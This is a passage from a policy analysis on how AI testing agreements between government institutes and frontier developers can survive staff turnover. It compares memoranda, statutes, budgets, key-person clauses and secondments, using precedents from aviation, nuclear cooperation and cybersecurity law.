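A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a contract that American law allows federal laboratories to make with outside partners. Both sides can contribute staff, equipment and know-how, but only the partner can contribute money. The law lets the laboratory keep some results confidential for up to five years and gives the partner a chance to license inventions from the work. If one side stops, the other can normally end the agreement and keep the rights it has already gained. Either side can usually leave at short notice, so a CRADA protects what the partners have already shared better than it protects future work. The members of NIST's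 AI consortium signed CRADAs, but the consortium may still have survived in name only.

Under a commercial contract, the injured side can claim compensation, and a court may sometimes order the other side to do what it agreed to do. Neither remedy is much use to a testing institute, because a lawsuit takes months or years, the model may be on sale within weeks, and missing a test causes no financial loss that a court could easily measure. A binding contract may still help when a key person leaves the company, because its lawyers will probably want somebody to decide whether to break the contract, whereas a successor can let an MOU lapse by not answering emails.

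### The British memoranda with three companies

The British government signed a memorandum with each of three frontier developers in 2025. The memoranda are not legally binding. They deal mainly with public services, science and economic growth, and each has a short passage on safety.

In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides undertake to continue Anthropic's research with UK AISI on the capabilities and risks of AI systems. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is looser, with joint work on risks that "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) goes furthest, with joint safety research and UK AISI receiving "priority technical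 access" to the company's frontier models.

| | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work | Existing research continues | Existing partnership may expand | Priority access to models, joint research, exchange of technical information |
| Contacts and successors | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Duration | Nothing | Nothing | 36 months |
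| Notice and exit | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Disputes | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Legally binding | No | No | No |

More than two years after Sunak announced "early or priority access", the Google DeepMind memorandum still doesn't define "priority". Priority access could mean getting a model without safeguards a month before launch, or getting the finished product slightly before other customers. A new manager at the company could therefore give UK AISI much less access than the old one did and still claim to be keeping the agreement.

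The parties to that memorandum are the Technology Secretary, acting for the Crown, and Google LLC, so nobody has to sign it again when Liz Kendall or Demis Hassabis leaves. By December, Kendall had already replaced Peter Kyle, who signed the agreement with Anthropic and, according to OpenAI (2025), the one with OpenAI. UK AISI kept examining OpenAI's models after the change, but it had also done so before the two sides had any memorandum of this kind, so little of this continuity is due to the memorandum.

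Only the Google DeepMind memorandum has an end date, around December 2028. Britain need not hold a general election until August 2029, so the memorandum may well expire under the government that signed it. The other two have no end date to prompt a review, so they can fall out of use without anyone discussing whether they still work.

These gaps may be smaller than they look, because the detailed rules on access may be in unpublished contracts. All three memoranda leave room for binding agreements, and a company would probably want confidentiality terms in writing before it handed over an unreleased model. A successor inside the institute could read any such contracts, but Parliament and the press could not use them to check whether access has shrunk.

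Mixing safety with other business could help the relationship last, since a new minister who cares only about growth would still have a reason to maintain it. It could also hide a decline in the safety work. Anthropic reports that the government later chose it to help build an AI assistant for the GOV.UK website, a project that built on the 2025 memorandum. This cooperation would look the same even if the safety research had stopped.

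UK AISI also has its own research memorandum with Google DeepMind. According to the institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, it covers shared data and ideas, joint publications, and initial research on two subjects: monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of misalignment, and AI's effect on the economy. Joint papers need particular researchers on both sides, so this agreement probably creates more working contacts than the one the minister signed.

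Other governments have taken a similar approach. The Australian Government's (2026) memorandum with Anthropic is a statement of intent. It has no legal effect and no end date, and it expressly does not commit either side to any future arrangement.

### Agreements between institutes

Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, and Michelle Donelan, the UK Technology Secretary, signed a memorandum for their governments' testing institutes on 1 April 2024, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The official summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), lists what the institutes intended to do: develop a shared approach to testing, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, explore staff exchanges, and share information as far as laws and contracts allow. Contracts can limit this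 sharing because a company can give one institute information on condition that the institute doesn't pass it on.

The summary contains nothing about duration, exit or successors. Within ten months both signatories had left office and both countries had changed government. The institutes nevertheless kept working together, and in July 2026 they jointly evaluated Kimi K3, the sort of test promised in the memorandum. It is less clear how much the 2024 text contributed to this, because both new governments wanted the partnership and wrote it into a new agreement.

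That agreement was the Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom, the institutes are to work on measurement and standards, study the most advanced models and exchange staff. The deal has several clauses that the British memoranda with companies lack. Either government can leave by written notice, and if they can't agree on a date, the deal ends 180 days after the notice. That would give the institutes time to finish their tests and perhaps find another basis for the work. A working group of ministers is to meet within six months of the deal taking effect, and formal talks are to follow every year.

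However, the deal isn't binding and commits no money. It also takes effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a wider trade agreement between the two countries, so a tariff dispute could delay it without either side giving notice, even if the testers work well together.

The UK and Australia signed a memorandum in May 2026 while the Australian institute was still "being established", according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The memorandum was therefore in place before most of the people who would carry it out. If the two institutes are testing models together in a few years, that will be better evidence that memoranda help sustain cooperation than any agreement that only formalised an existing relationship.

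### Key-person clauses

A key-person clause gives one party a right, such as approving a replacement or ending the agreement, if a named person leaves the other party. Such clauses are common in private investment funds, where investors commit money for about ten years largely because they trust a few managers' judgement. If those managers leave or stop giving the fund most of their time, the fund typically has to pause new investments until the investors approve a replacement. If they don't approve one within a set period, often about six months, the pause usually becomes permanent, though the fund keeps managing what it already owns.

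The US government has a milder rule for projects it funds, 2 CFR 200.308 (eCFR, *Revision of budget and program plans*). A university or other recipient needs written approval before changing key personnel whom the award identifies "by name or position". It also needs approval if the project's director or principal investigator withdraws for more than three months, or cuts their time on the project by 25%. The agency should answer within 30 days, or say in writing when it will.

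The rule on time is particularly useful because it covers people who keep the title but stop doing the work, and a rule about resignations would not. In AI testing, one example could be a company's safety lead who moves to another project and is too busy to arrange access. But the federal rule applies only to the recipient. The agency can replace its own officials without asking anybody, so a similar rule in a testing agreement would have to apply to both sides.

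The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) referred to "a key person specified in the application or the Federal award". The current phrase "by name or position" makes it explicit that an agency can protect a role without naming an individual.

The wrong kind of clause would make AI cooperation depend more on individuals. If a developer may stop sending models when the institute's head of testing resigns, every such resignation gives the developer a chance to leave, and the head of testing gains power over both sides by threatening to resign. In the repeated game described earlier, this lowers the probability that cooperation survives a departure, which weakens everyone's reason to cooperate now. Fund investors accept this risk because they are paying for particular people's judgement.

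A developer has a fair claim to some say in who is appointed, since strangers will be handling its unreleased model. A better clause would set the qualifications for the post, let the developer object to a new appointment within 30 days for stated reasons, and keep access open under the deputy in the meantime. The federal rule is closer to this than the fund clause, although an agency that wanted to end a project could still reject every candidate.

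### Whether contracts replace trust

Poppo and Zenger (2002), in *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, used survey data on how companies buy information services and found that contracts and trust went together. Managers with more customised contracts also relied more on norms such as sharing information, and the combination was linked to better results. These findings count against the argument, made by some researchers, that asking a friendly partner for such clauses would do harm because a contract signals distrust.

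In WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*, Zenger explains that a contract reduces how much each side must take on trust, which makes it easier to trust the other on the rest. He also thinks managers underrate contracts because they are asked about them once the relationship is established, when the text no longer seems to matter, though it may have been vital at the beginning. A successor has to build the personal relationship from the start, so the text probably matters most in the months after a departure, although Poppo and Zenger did not test that.

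*Revisiting the interplay between contractual and relational governance* (Cao and Lumineau, 2015) combined 149 studies covering 33,051 relationships between organisations and again found that contracts and trust tend to occur together. This doesn't show that contracts create trust, because partners who already trust each other may be more willing to invest in a detailed contract, and important deals may involve more of both.

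There is also evidence that contracts can harm cooperation. In the experiments and field studies of *The Hidden Cost of Contracts on Relationships and Performance*, people who had a contract expected more conflict and then cooperated less, and teams did poorly under contracts with sanctions. Larsen and Lyngsie (2017), in *Ambiguous Adaptation*, studied clients of international service providers. Longer contracts and investment in the relationship each made the two sides less likely to part early, but adding that investment to a long contract made an early end more likely. Their explanation is that when something unexpected happens, the fair response under the contract differs from the fair response based on the relationship. For example, a tester might insist on the 30 days in the contract, while the company thinks a good partner would accept ten.

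The type of clause may explain part of the disagreement. Malhotra and Lumineau (2011), in *Trust and collaboration in the aftermath of conflict*, examined 102 business disputes from the files of one law firm in Western Europe. They distinguished control clauses, which guard against cheating, from coordination clauses, which set out who does what and when. Control clauses made each side think the other more competent but less well-meaning, and on balance less worth working with again. Coordination clauses raised confidence in the other side's competence and made the two sides more likely to continue working together.

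Every relationship in that study was already in a dispute that had reached a lawyer, which is a harsher shock than most resignations. The distinction is still useful for AI agreements because most of the clauses that help after a departure are coordination clauses. A developer is unlikely to take offence at being asked to name a deputy, for example.

### Fifty years of aviation reports

The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others about mistakes and hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants this information, but it also punishes pilots who break its rules, and its own first attempt at such a scheme failed. NASA therefore agreed to receive the reports, remove the names and analyse the contents. The two agencies signed a memorandum of agreement on 15 August 1975, according to the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*.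 The FAA funds the system, and a contractor has run it day to day since 1976, as Flying magazine recounts.

The documents that govern the system include the memoranda, interagency agreements that NASA and the FAA renew every five years, and a federal regulation that stops the FAA from using the reports to discipline the people who sent them (NASA, 2021). Pilots therefore don't need to trust whoever is running the FAA.

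The documents also record the reason for the arrangement. An early FAA circular explained that a third party would better protect the anonymity of people who report, which would bring in more information. The FAA's *AC 00-46F* (2021) gives almost the same explanation more than forty years later. Hardly anyone who made the original decision can still be in their jobs, but a new official can look up why the FAA doesn't collect the reports itself.

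Langhorne Bond, who took over the FAA after the agreement was in place, announced in 1979 that he planned to modify the system. The system remained in place after he left, and the agencies amended their memorandum in 1983 and 1987. Being able to amend the memorandum probably helped, since leaders who disliked part of it could revise it instead of scrapping it.

The agreement has lasted for several reasons besides its text. The FAA still needs the information, NASA gets paid for the work, and both agencies belong to the same government. Pilots gain protection by reporting, so thousands of people outside both agencies have a reason to want the system to continue. An AI testing agreement that only a few specialists know about has no comparable group of outside supporters.

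### American and Russian nuclear laboratories

Scientists at American and Russian nuclear laboratories had strong personal ties as well as a formal agreement. Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, first visited his Russian counterparts in 1992 and went back dozens of times over more than twenty years. Also in 1992, the two governments signed an "umbrella" agreement that became the basis for their joint work to secure or destroy Russian weapons of mass destruction (Horner and Collina, *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back*).

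The agreement covered the Pentagon's programme and some similar work by the Energy Department, which runs the American laboratories. It settled who was liable if something went wrong, exempted the work from taxes and gave Americans the right to visit certain sites, according to the Arms Control Association. Friendships between scientists can't provide any of these guarantees, because a Russian physicist could invite an American colleague to a laboratory but could not promise an American contractor protection from lawsuits after an accident.

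In 2006 the two sides extended the agreement one day before it was due to expire. Russian officials had complained that the liability terms favoured Washington, but they accepted them again that year before refusing them in 2013. The approaching deadline disrupted work before the agreement had lapsed. According to a later account from the Arms Control Association, managers waited for the outcome while the two governments negotiated, and many projects slowed or stopped.

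On 14 June 2013, three days before the expiry, the governments signed a narrower protocol under a separate 2003 agreement. The Energy Department could continue its nuclear security work with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, but work with the Russian Defence Ministry ended. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2013) noted that the US would no longer help dismantle missiles, bombers and chemical weapons.

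The White House's *United States and Russian Federation Sign New Bilateral Framework* (2013) presented the framework as the next step in a long partnership, while some congressional staff told Horner and Collina that it looked more like the end of the programme. The staff were closer to the truth, since the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* later described cooperation with Russia as having "nearly stopped".

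Many of the projects with Rosatom were supposed to run until 2018, but most ended around the end of 2014, after Russia's annexation of Crimea badly damaged relations. According to the Arms Control Association, Rosatom then said it would resume cooperation when the Americans were ready, on the basis of equality and mutual respect. The 2013 protocol was still in force, but little of the cooperation with Rosatom continued.

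Departures explain very little of this. Hecker and others on both sides wanted to continue, and Vladimir Putin was president both when Russia accepted the old terms in 2006 and when it rejected them in 2013. Russia's view of its interests had changed. It needed American money less than it had in the 1990s and resented terms written when it had needed help.

The expiry date made it easier for Russia to act on that view, because it only had to decline to renew. Without one, Russia would have had to withdraw openly, which might have delayed the end but probably would not have prevented it. The aviation agreements also come up for renewal every five years, without visible harm, because both agencies still want the system each time. An expiry date therefore guards against an agreement continuing in name only, but it is a risk when relations between the parties are likely to worsen. An institute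 that fears a sudden break more than a slow decline would be safer with the clause in the Technology Prosperity Deal, which keeps the agreement in force until six months after a party gives notice.

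## Statutes and budgets

In 2026 the Trump administration could pause the US testing centre's reports, rename the centre and reopen its agreements without asking Congress, because no statute set out the centre's duties. A memorandum lasts only as long as both parties want it, whereas a statute binds even officials who never agreed to it and stays in force until it expires or legislators change it. After a law passes, several steps remain, and cooperation can still fail at each of them.

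### From a law to a working institute

A minister who sets up an institute by internal decision can close it the same way, and a successor can quietly merge it into another office. If a legislature created the institute, closing it normally takes another law, so its supporters have time to object. But an institute created by law can still have unfilled posts. In 2024 the EU AI Office was backed by the new AI Act, but CFG pointed out that it had no chief scientist and no head of its AI safety unit more than 104 days after its launch. UK AISI, which has no statute, had recruited experienced researchers from leading companies and published a progress report within 81 days.

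A law can also give the institute a duty that each new director inherits, though its effect depends on the wording. If the law had required the American centre only to evaluate models, the centre could still have obeyed the White House in June 2026 by evaluating them and publishing nothing. A duty to publish results within, say, 60 days would have given its director a legal reason to refuse.

Funding a programme in the United States takes two further steps. An authorisation approves the programme and usually specifies a sum for it. An appropriation is a separate law, normally passed every year, that lets the agency spend money. Congress can do either without the other. For fiscal 2026 it appropriated up to $10 million for the testing centre, which it had never authorised, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre had also received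 $10 million for 2024/25, so its budget stayed flat while it took on more companies.

The centre is also exposed to cuts at its parent agency, NIST. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *House panel reins in Trump's proposed cuts to science funding*, reports that NIST had $1.85 billion in 2026, that Trump requested $854 million for 2027, and that a House subcommittee proposed $1.3 billion. Part of the difference is earmarks, projects chosen by individual members of Congress. Without earmarks, the cut is about 28% under Trump's request and 14% under the House bill. An agency that has to save money will probably first protect the work that the law requires, and NIST is not yet legally required to test AI models.

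A statute can also protect those who share information. A company's lawyers may fear that talking to competitors will break antitrust law, or that a document given to the government will turn up in a lawsuit. A trusted official can promise discretion, but it takes a legislature to suspend the laws that create these risks, and that protection remains after the official leaves.

None of this prevents neglect. Without repealing any law, a government that dislikes an institute can leave its posts vacant, request less money for it and give the interesting work to another organisation.

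### Four institutes and their legal footing

| Body | Legal basis in late 2026 | Money | Would closing it need a new law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre | Decision of the executive branch, with no authorising statute | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | No |
| UK AISI | Part of a government department, with no statute of its own | £66 million a year | No |
| EU AI Office | Decision of the European Commission, with tasks under the AI Act | €46.5 million to set it up in 2024 | Not to reorganise it, but the Commission would still have to enforce the Act |
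| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Named in the AI framework act, in force since January 2026 | The act allows government contributions | Probably not, because the act permits the institute without requiring it |

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them itself and fine a company that refuses access. The other three bodies mostly rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily. But CFG warned that the office's double role could make it harder to win companies' trust, since a company may hesitate to tell its regulator about a problem. Some companies also told CFG that they worked with UK AISI because it did the best work. That evidence is anecdotal and dates from 2024, before the Commission could enforce the rules on these models, so the comparison may change once the Commission has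 used its powers.

South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024, before its framework act on AI came into force. Although the act names the institute, it says only that the science minister "may" operate it, so a later minister who lost interest might not be obliged to keep it running.

Britain has instead relied on long-term funding. The government promised to keep UK AISI's yearly funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030, and Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its own institute. An institute with several years of funding can hire people and plan tests without waiting for an annual vote. A new government can still revise such a promise, but it has to decide to, whereas an American programme can lose its money because Congress fails to agree.

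The best-funded of the four institutes therefore has no statute. It survived the 2024 change of government, but both British governments wanted it. Legal protection matters most when a government wants to end the work, and none of the four is known to have faced such a government.

### The bills to make the American centre permanent

In January 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, announced a bill to establish the centre in law. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, he said it was unhealthy for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", and that the government needed something with a long-term mission. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the centre should have a statute. But Obernolte stressed its evaluations of models, while Kratsios wanted it to focus on standards, and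 a statute could make either focus permanent.

Two proposals followed in June.

| | Great American AI Act | AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Discussion draft of 269 pages | Short bill on the centre |
| Money authorised | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029 | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 |
| State AI laws | Would override many of them | Not part of the committee's debate |
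| Progress | Its authors split it into 11 bills | Unanimous committee vote |

FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports the larger sum. The shorter bill had one Democratic and three Republican co-sponsors, according to the US Congress's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), and the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0.

Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called its $20 million budget "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He did the same with an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. Babin, the committee's chairman, suggested in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that even the proposed increases might be too small. The bill moved forward with the original budget, and Congress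 would still have to appropriate the money each year.

The centre might not become permanent either. According to PRIA, a service that summarises bills automatically, the section authorising the centre would expire five years after enactment. If that is right and the bill became law in December 2026, the authority would end in December 2031, with most of the last budgeted year left.

By mid-September none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. Then Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. The Russian business newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* that House Republicans still hoped to pass the legislation before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Any bill that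 hasn't passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced.

Codification therefore needs its own champion, and Obernolte is about to lose the advantages of being in the majority to Lori Trahan, his Democratic co-author on the wider package. The unanimous committee vote suggests that a new majority would have little reason to oppose a short bill on the centre, though it may have other priorities.

### Laws that bind the companies

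A legislature can also require the company to provide access. Voluntary access depends on someone inside the company wanting it enough to arrange it. When the law requires access, the company can be penalised for not providing it, whoever works there, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the work going after the head of safety leaves.

| State law | Duties of the largest developers | When they apply |
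|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, report serious safety incidents to the state | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar plans and disclosures, with incident reports within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly audits | From 2028 |

Suppose the head of safety at a Californian company resigns a week before a launch. The successor can legally ignore messages from UK AISI. But the company still has to publish its report on the new model, including a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. If the successor weakens the company's risk plan in any important way, the company has to publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. Outsiders can then see a decline they might otherwise have missed for a year.

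The Illinois audits should help check whether a company does what its documents promise, which disclosure alone can't do. They also recur every year, so one missed handover matters less. None has taken place yet, and an indifferent company may still do only the minimum needed to satisfy an auditor.

Much still depends on individuals. A committed team will probably write a more useful report than a reluctant one under the same law. Neither California nor New York requires a developer to give a model to a government institute before release, and this access, which UK AISI and the US testing centre need most, remains voluntary. A company has to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but it may use few or none.

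Congress could also override the state laws. The original Great American AI Act would have overridden, for three years, state rules on how companies build models, and Saxena reports that federal laws would have replaced the frontier safety laws of all three states. The federal replacement, the FRONTIER Act, also includes incident reports and reviews by independent organisations. Unions and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected to restricting the states, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

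On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would set a federal minimum and let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. The revised version would do more for continuity, because Congress and several state legislatures would have to act to end all the duties. This resembles Rogan's finding on separate control, although here the links are laws. If federal law completely replaced the state laws, a single change in Washington would affect every developer at once.

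### An agency with a statute and no confirmed director

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is a harder test of what statutes can do. Congress created it in 2018 to help companies and public bodies defend their networks. Its last Senate-confirmed director left in January 2025, and the agency then lost about a third of its staff. When Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, in November 2026, CISA had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*).

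The law probably made the post harder to fill. The Senate has to confirm the director, so outsiders vet the candidate, but senators can also delay a nominee to win concessions on other matters. Senators did this several times to Sean Plankey, who withdrew in April 2026 (Starks, 2026, *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*). The US testing centre has no such requirement, and the government named a replacement for Collin Burns within days. That replacement lasted three months, so the quicker process did not produce stable leadership either.

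Another law limits how long an acting official can serve, in this case to 210 days. As the limit approached for Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director since February, officials were reportedly considering calling him the "senior official performing the duties of" director instead. The limit is meant to make presidents nominate someone, and it does little if officials can avoid it by changing a title. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at a Washington think tank, told Starks that a nomination would pause the limit, and LoSapio was nominated about a week later.

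Andersen's time in charge also suggests that individuals matter a good deal even with a statute. Leaders of both parties on the House committee that oversees CISA praised him. John Zangardi, a former official at its parent department, said that morale had recovered and that the agency was getting much better. The statute was the same a year earlier, when Zangardi described the situation as "pretty stark". These are only a few opinions, and some recovery would be expected after a year of heavy cuts, but they come from people with different political interests.

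The agency kept working, and in November 2026 it released a more detailed form for reporting cyberattacks, designed to help it spot connections between incidents. Chris Butera, who commented on the form for the agency, was himself in an acting post.

Montgomery blames the long vacancy on Trump's hostility to CISA, which made the president's staff reluctant to mention the agency to him. The same hostility may help explain the staff cuts. If so, presidential policy both left CISA without a director and weakened it, and a confirmed director might have softened the cuts without preventing them. The statute may have saved CISA from closure, because a hostile president could more easily have closed an institute with no legal basis, though nobody has shown that Trump tried to abolish CISA and failed.

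### A sharing law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) protects companies that share technical signs of cyberattacks, and defences against them, with the government or each other. According to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), it exempts this sharing from antitrust law, keeps commercial information confidential and preserves the secrecy of lawyers' advice. It would probably not cover a test result showing that an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon, because that is not a sign of a cyberattack.

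Congress gave the law a ten-year limit, and then struggled to renew it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | The law lapses as the government shuts down |
| November 2025 | The deal to reopen the government extends it to 30 January 2026 |
| Early February 2026 | After another short lapse, Congress extends it to 30 September, with retroactive effect |
| September 2026 | A temporary funding bill extends it to 11 December |
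| 3 December 2026 | Senators are still negotiating a package that could contain a longer extension |

It is hard to tell how the lapses affected sharing, because nobody seems to have published a count of what companies shared before, during and after them. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) said the first lapse had a limited real-world effect, but gave no figures. The best available numbers are older. According to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025), the Department of Homeland Security shared 300,000 threat indicators and defensive measures with private organisations in 2017, and 12 million in 2020.

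That is a fortyfold rise, but the law was already in force in 2017, so its existence alone can't explain the difference. Seven agencies had written procedures for sharing under it, and that administrative work may explain some of the growth. The figures also count what the government gave companies, whereas the legal protections matter most for what companies give the government.

If the first lapse did little harm, that may be because it lasted only about six weeks, companies had ten years of habit behind them, and many may have expected Congress to renew the protection retroactively, as it eventually did. Companies might behave differently if the law lapsed for a year with no renewal in sight. Business groups warn of serious damage, but they benefit from protection against lawsuits, so their warnings are not independent evidence.

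The repeated deadlines have tied the law to unrelated disputes. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, as a roadblock to an otherwise bipartisan renewal because he wants it to address free speech. The House put an extension to 2035 into its annual defence bill, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own version in July, in a vote of 50 to 46. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026), the Democratic leader cited military action involving Iran and the overall cost. Richman (2026) reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that Iran was still an obstacle on 3 December, eight days before the deadline.

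Gold Eagle, a new AI programme, also relies on the protections of the law, which is about to expire. The programme has offices, staff and the president's support, but industry associations told House leaders that a lapse would put it fundamentally at risk.

The expiry clause in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has mostly produced deadlines, although the usual argument for such clauses is that they make legislators review a law instead of letting it grow out of date. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) notes that the February extension changed only the date. The House's long extension would revise the text, for example by defining AI, so the clause may yet lead to a review.

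A law's expiry is less dangerous if work already under way can continue for a time. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies collect the communications of people abroad, lapsed on 12 June 2026. Congress had already allowed surveillance certified by a court before the lapse to continue until the certification ran out, in this case in March 2027. *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* (Shutt, 2026) reports that experts expected collection to continue, although Senator Chuck Grassley warned that lawsuits might interrupt it. An AI testing law could similarly let institutes finish tests, and keep shared information protected, for a fixed period after the law expired.

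Tulsi Gabbard's departure as Director of National Intelligence contributed to that lapse. Trump chose Bill Pulte to run her office temporarily, Democrats did not trust him, and the negotiations stopped. A dispute over a temporary appointment could hardly have threatened an established programme in this way if the programme had no expiry date.

### The case against statutes

The most obvious objection is that statutes are slow. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, to report major cyberattacks within 72 hours. The requirement had still not taken effect in November 2026, and AI developers could release several generations of models in that time. CISA published a draft rule in April 2024, received many complaints about its cost and scope, and sent a final version for White House review only in October 2026, according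 to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

Much of this delay arose because Congress left the details to an agency. California put more of them in SB 53 itself, and the law took effect about three months after the governor signed it. But details in a statute are harder to correct. For example, the FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, and a company might later build an equally dangerous model with less. Legislators could let an agency adjust the figure, though this would add some delay. For AI testing, the statute should probably establish the institute, require it to test and publish, and protect shared information, while leaving test methods and schedules to agreements that can change with each model.

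Legislators might also preserve the wrong institute. The cap on technical experts in H.R. 9363 could hold the centre back for years if nobody removes it, and a statute written around Kratsios's priorities might leave little room for testing. Informal institutes can change course more easily. These risks are a good reason to keep the duties in a statute broad, and perhaps to legislate only after an institute has worked for a few years. The American centre has been testing models since 2024, so legislators would probably learn less by waiting now than they would have then.

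The objection about political exposure is harder to answer. An institute that the legislature has never voted on can stay out of party disputes, and the US testing centre may have survived the 2025 change of government partly because the new administration could rename and redirect it without a fight. Once an institute's future depends on a bill, opponents can demand concessions in return for supporting it. The centre's bill passed its committee unanimously, though, and most of the controversy was about the attempt to override state laws in the same package. Politics also affected the centre in 2026 even though it had no statute. If the centre had been legally required to publish, the administration could have stopped its reports only by asking Congress to change the law or by openly ignoring it.

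## Joint posts, secondments and handovers

A law can require an institute to test models, and an agreement can name which posts deal with each other, but a newcomer still has to learn whom to ask and how. That knowledge is safest if several people have it before anyone leaves. Two organisations can arrange this by sharing an employee, lending one, pairing their contacts, or letting outsiders work on their premises.

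### Four designs

In a shared post, one person works for two organisations at once. Yarin Gal was research director of the British task force, and then of UK AISI, while remaining a professor at Oxford. The two employers normally split the salary, and each directs its own part of the work. The holder soon knows people on both sides, but a shared post can make the relationship more fragile, because one resignation removes a contact from each organisation. The arrangement helps only if the holder brings colleagues into the work and both employers refill the post.

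In a secondment, an employee of one organisation works at another for a fixed period and then returns. Afterwards, the host's staff know somebody at the home organisation, and the secondee knows how the host works in practice. Each secondment creates a few contacts, so a series of them can create many.

With paired contacts, each side appoints two people to the relationship and staggers their terms. For example, if terms last two years and begin a year apart, one person on each side changes every year, and the other can introduce the newcomer. In the earlier worked example, each side had one champion, who stayed another year with probability 0.7, so the chance that both stayed was only 0.49. With two contacts on each side, the chance that at least one remains on each side is (1 − 0.3²)², or about 0.83. At the same discount factor of 0.9, this raises the effective discount factor from 0.441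 to about 0.75. Cooperation needed only 0.5, so it could be sustained even if it always ended when one side lost both its contacts.

This assumes that people leave independently and that each side fills a vacancy within the year. A reorganisation that removes both contacts at once would undo most of the benefit. In Rogan's study, one exit similarly endangered several accounts at the same agency.

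An embedded evaluator works inside a company to examine it on behalf of an outside organisation. The evaluator's team may get to know dozens of employees, whereas an outside tester may deal with two or three.

| Design | Who pays | Who manages | What the person may see | End of the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared post | Usually both organisations | Each, for its share of the work | Material from both, within each one's rules | Both have to agree to refill the post |
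| Secondment | Often the home employer, sometimes with money from the host | The host, day to day | What the host allows | The person goes home |
| Paired contacts | Each side pays its own | Each side manages its own | What the testing agreement allows | The remaining contact trains the next one |
| Embedded evaluator | The evaluator's funders or the company | The evaluator | What the company allows | The team leaves, and the company decides whether to invite another |

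### Lending staff to governments

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets American federal agencies exchange staff with state and local governments, universities and some non-profit organisations. An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more. The two organisations can divide the cost however they like, and they record the arrangement in a written agreement. People who join an agency from outside have to follow federal ethics and conflict-of-interest rules. Either organisation can end the assignment early.

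A federal employee seconded to another organisation under the act must afterwards work for the government for at least as long as the assignment lasted, or repay some of the assignment's costs. This protects continuity, because otherwise the host could keep the secondee and the agency would lose what it hoped to learn. The act does not impose this duty on people seconded into the government.

The act allows exchanges like Stanford's loan of Reich to the US testing centre. It doesn't cover profit-making companies, so an Anthropic engineer who wanted to spend a year at the centre would normally have to resign and become a government employee. A non-profit evaluator might qualify. The exclusion makes it harder to bring in company engineers, who know best how to arrange a test, but few developers would want a competitor's employee examining their unreleased models.

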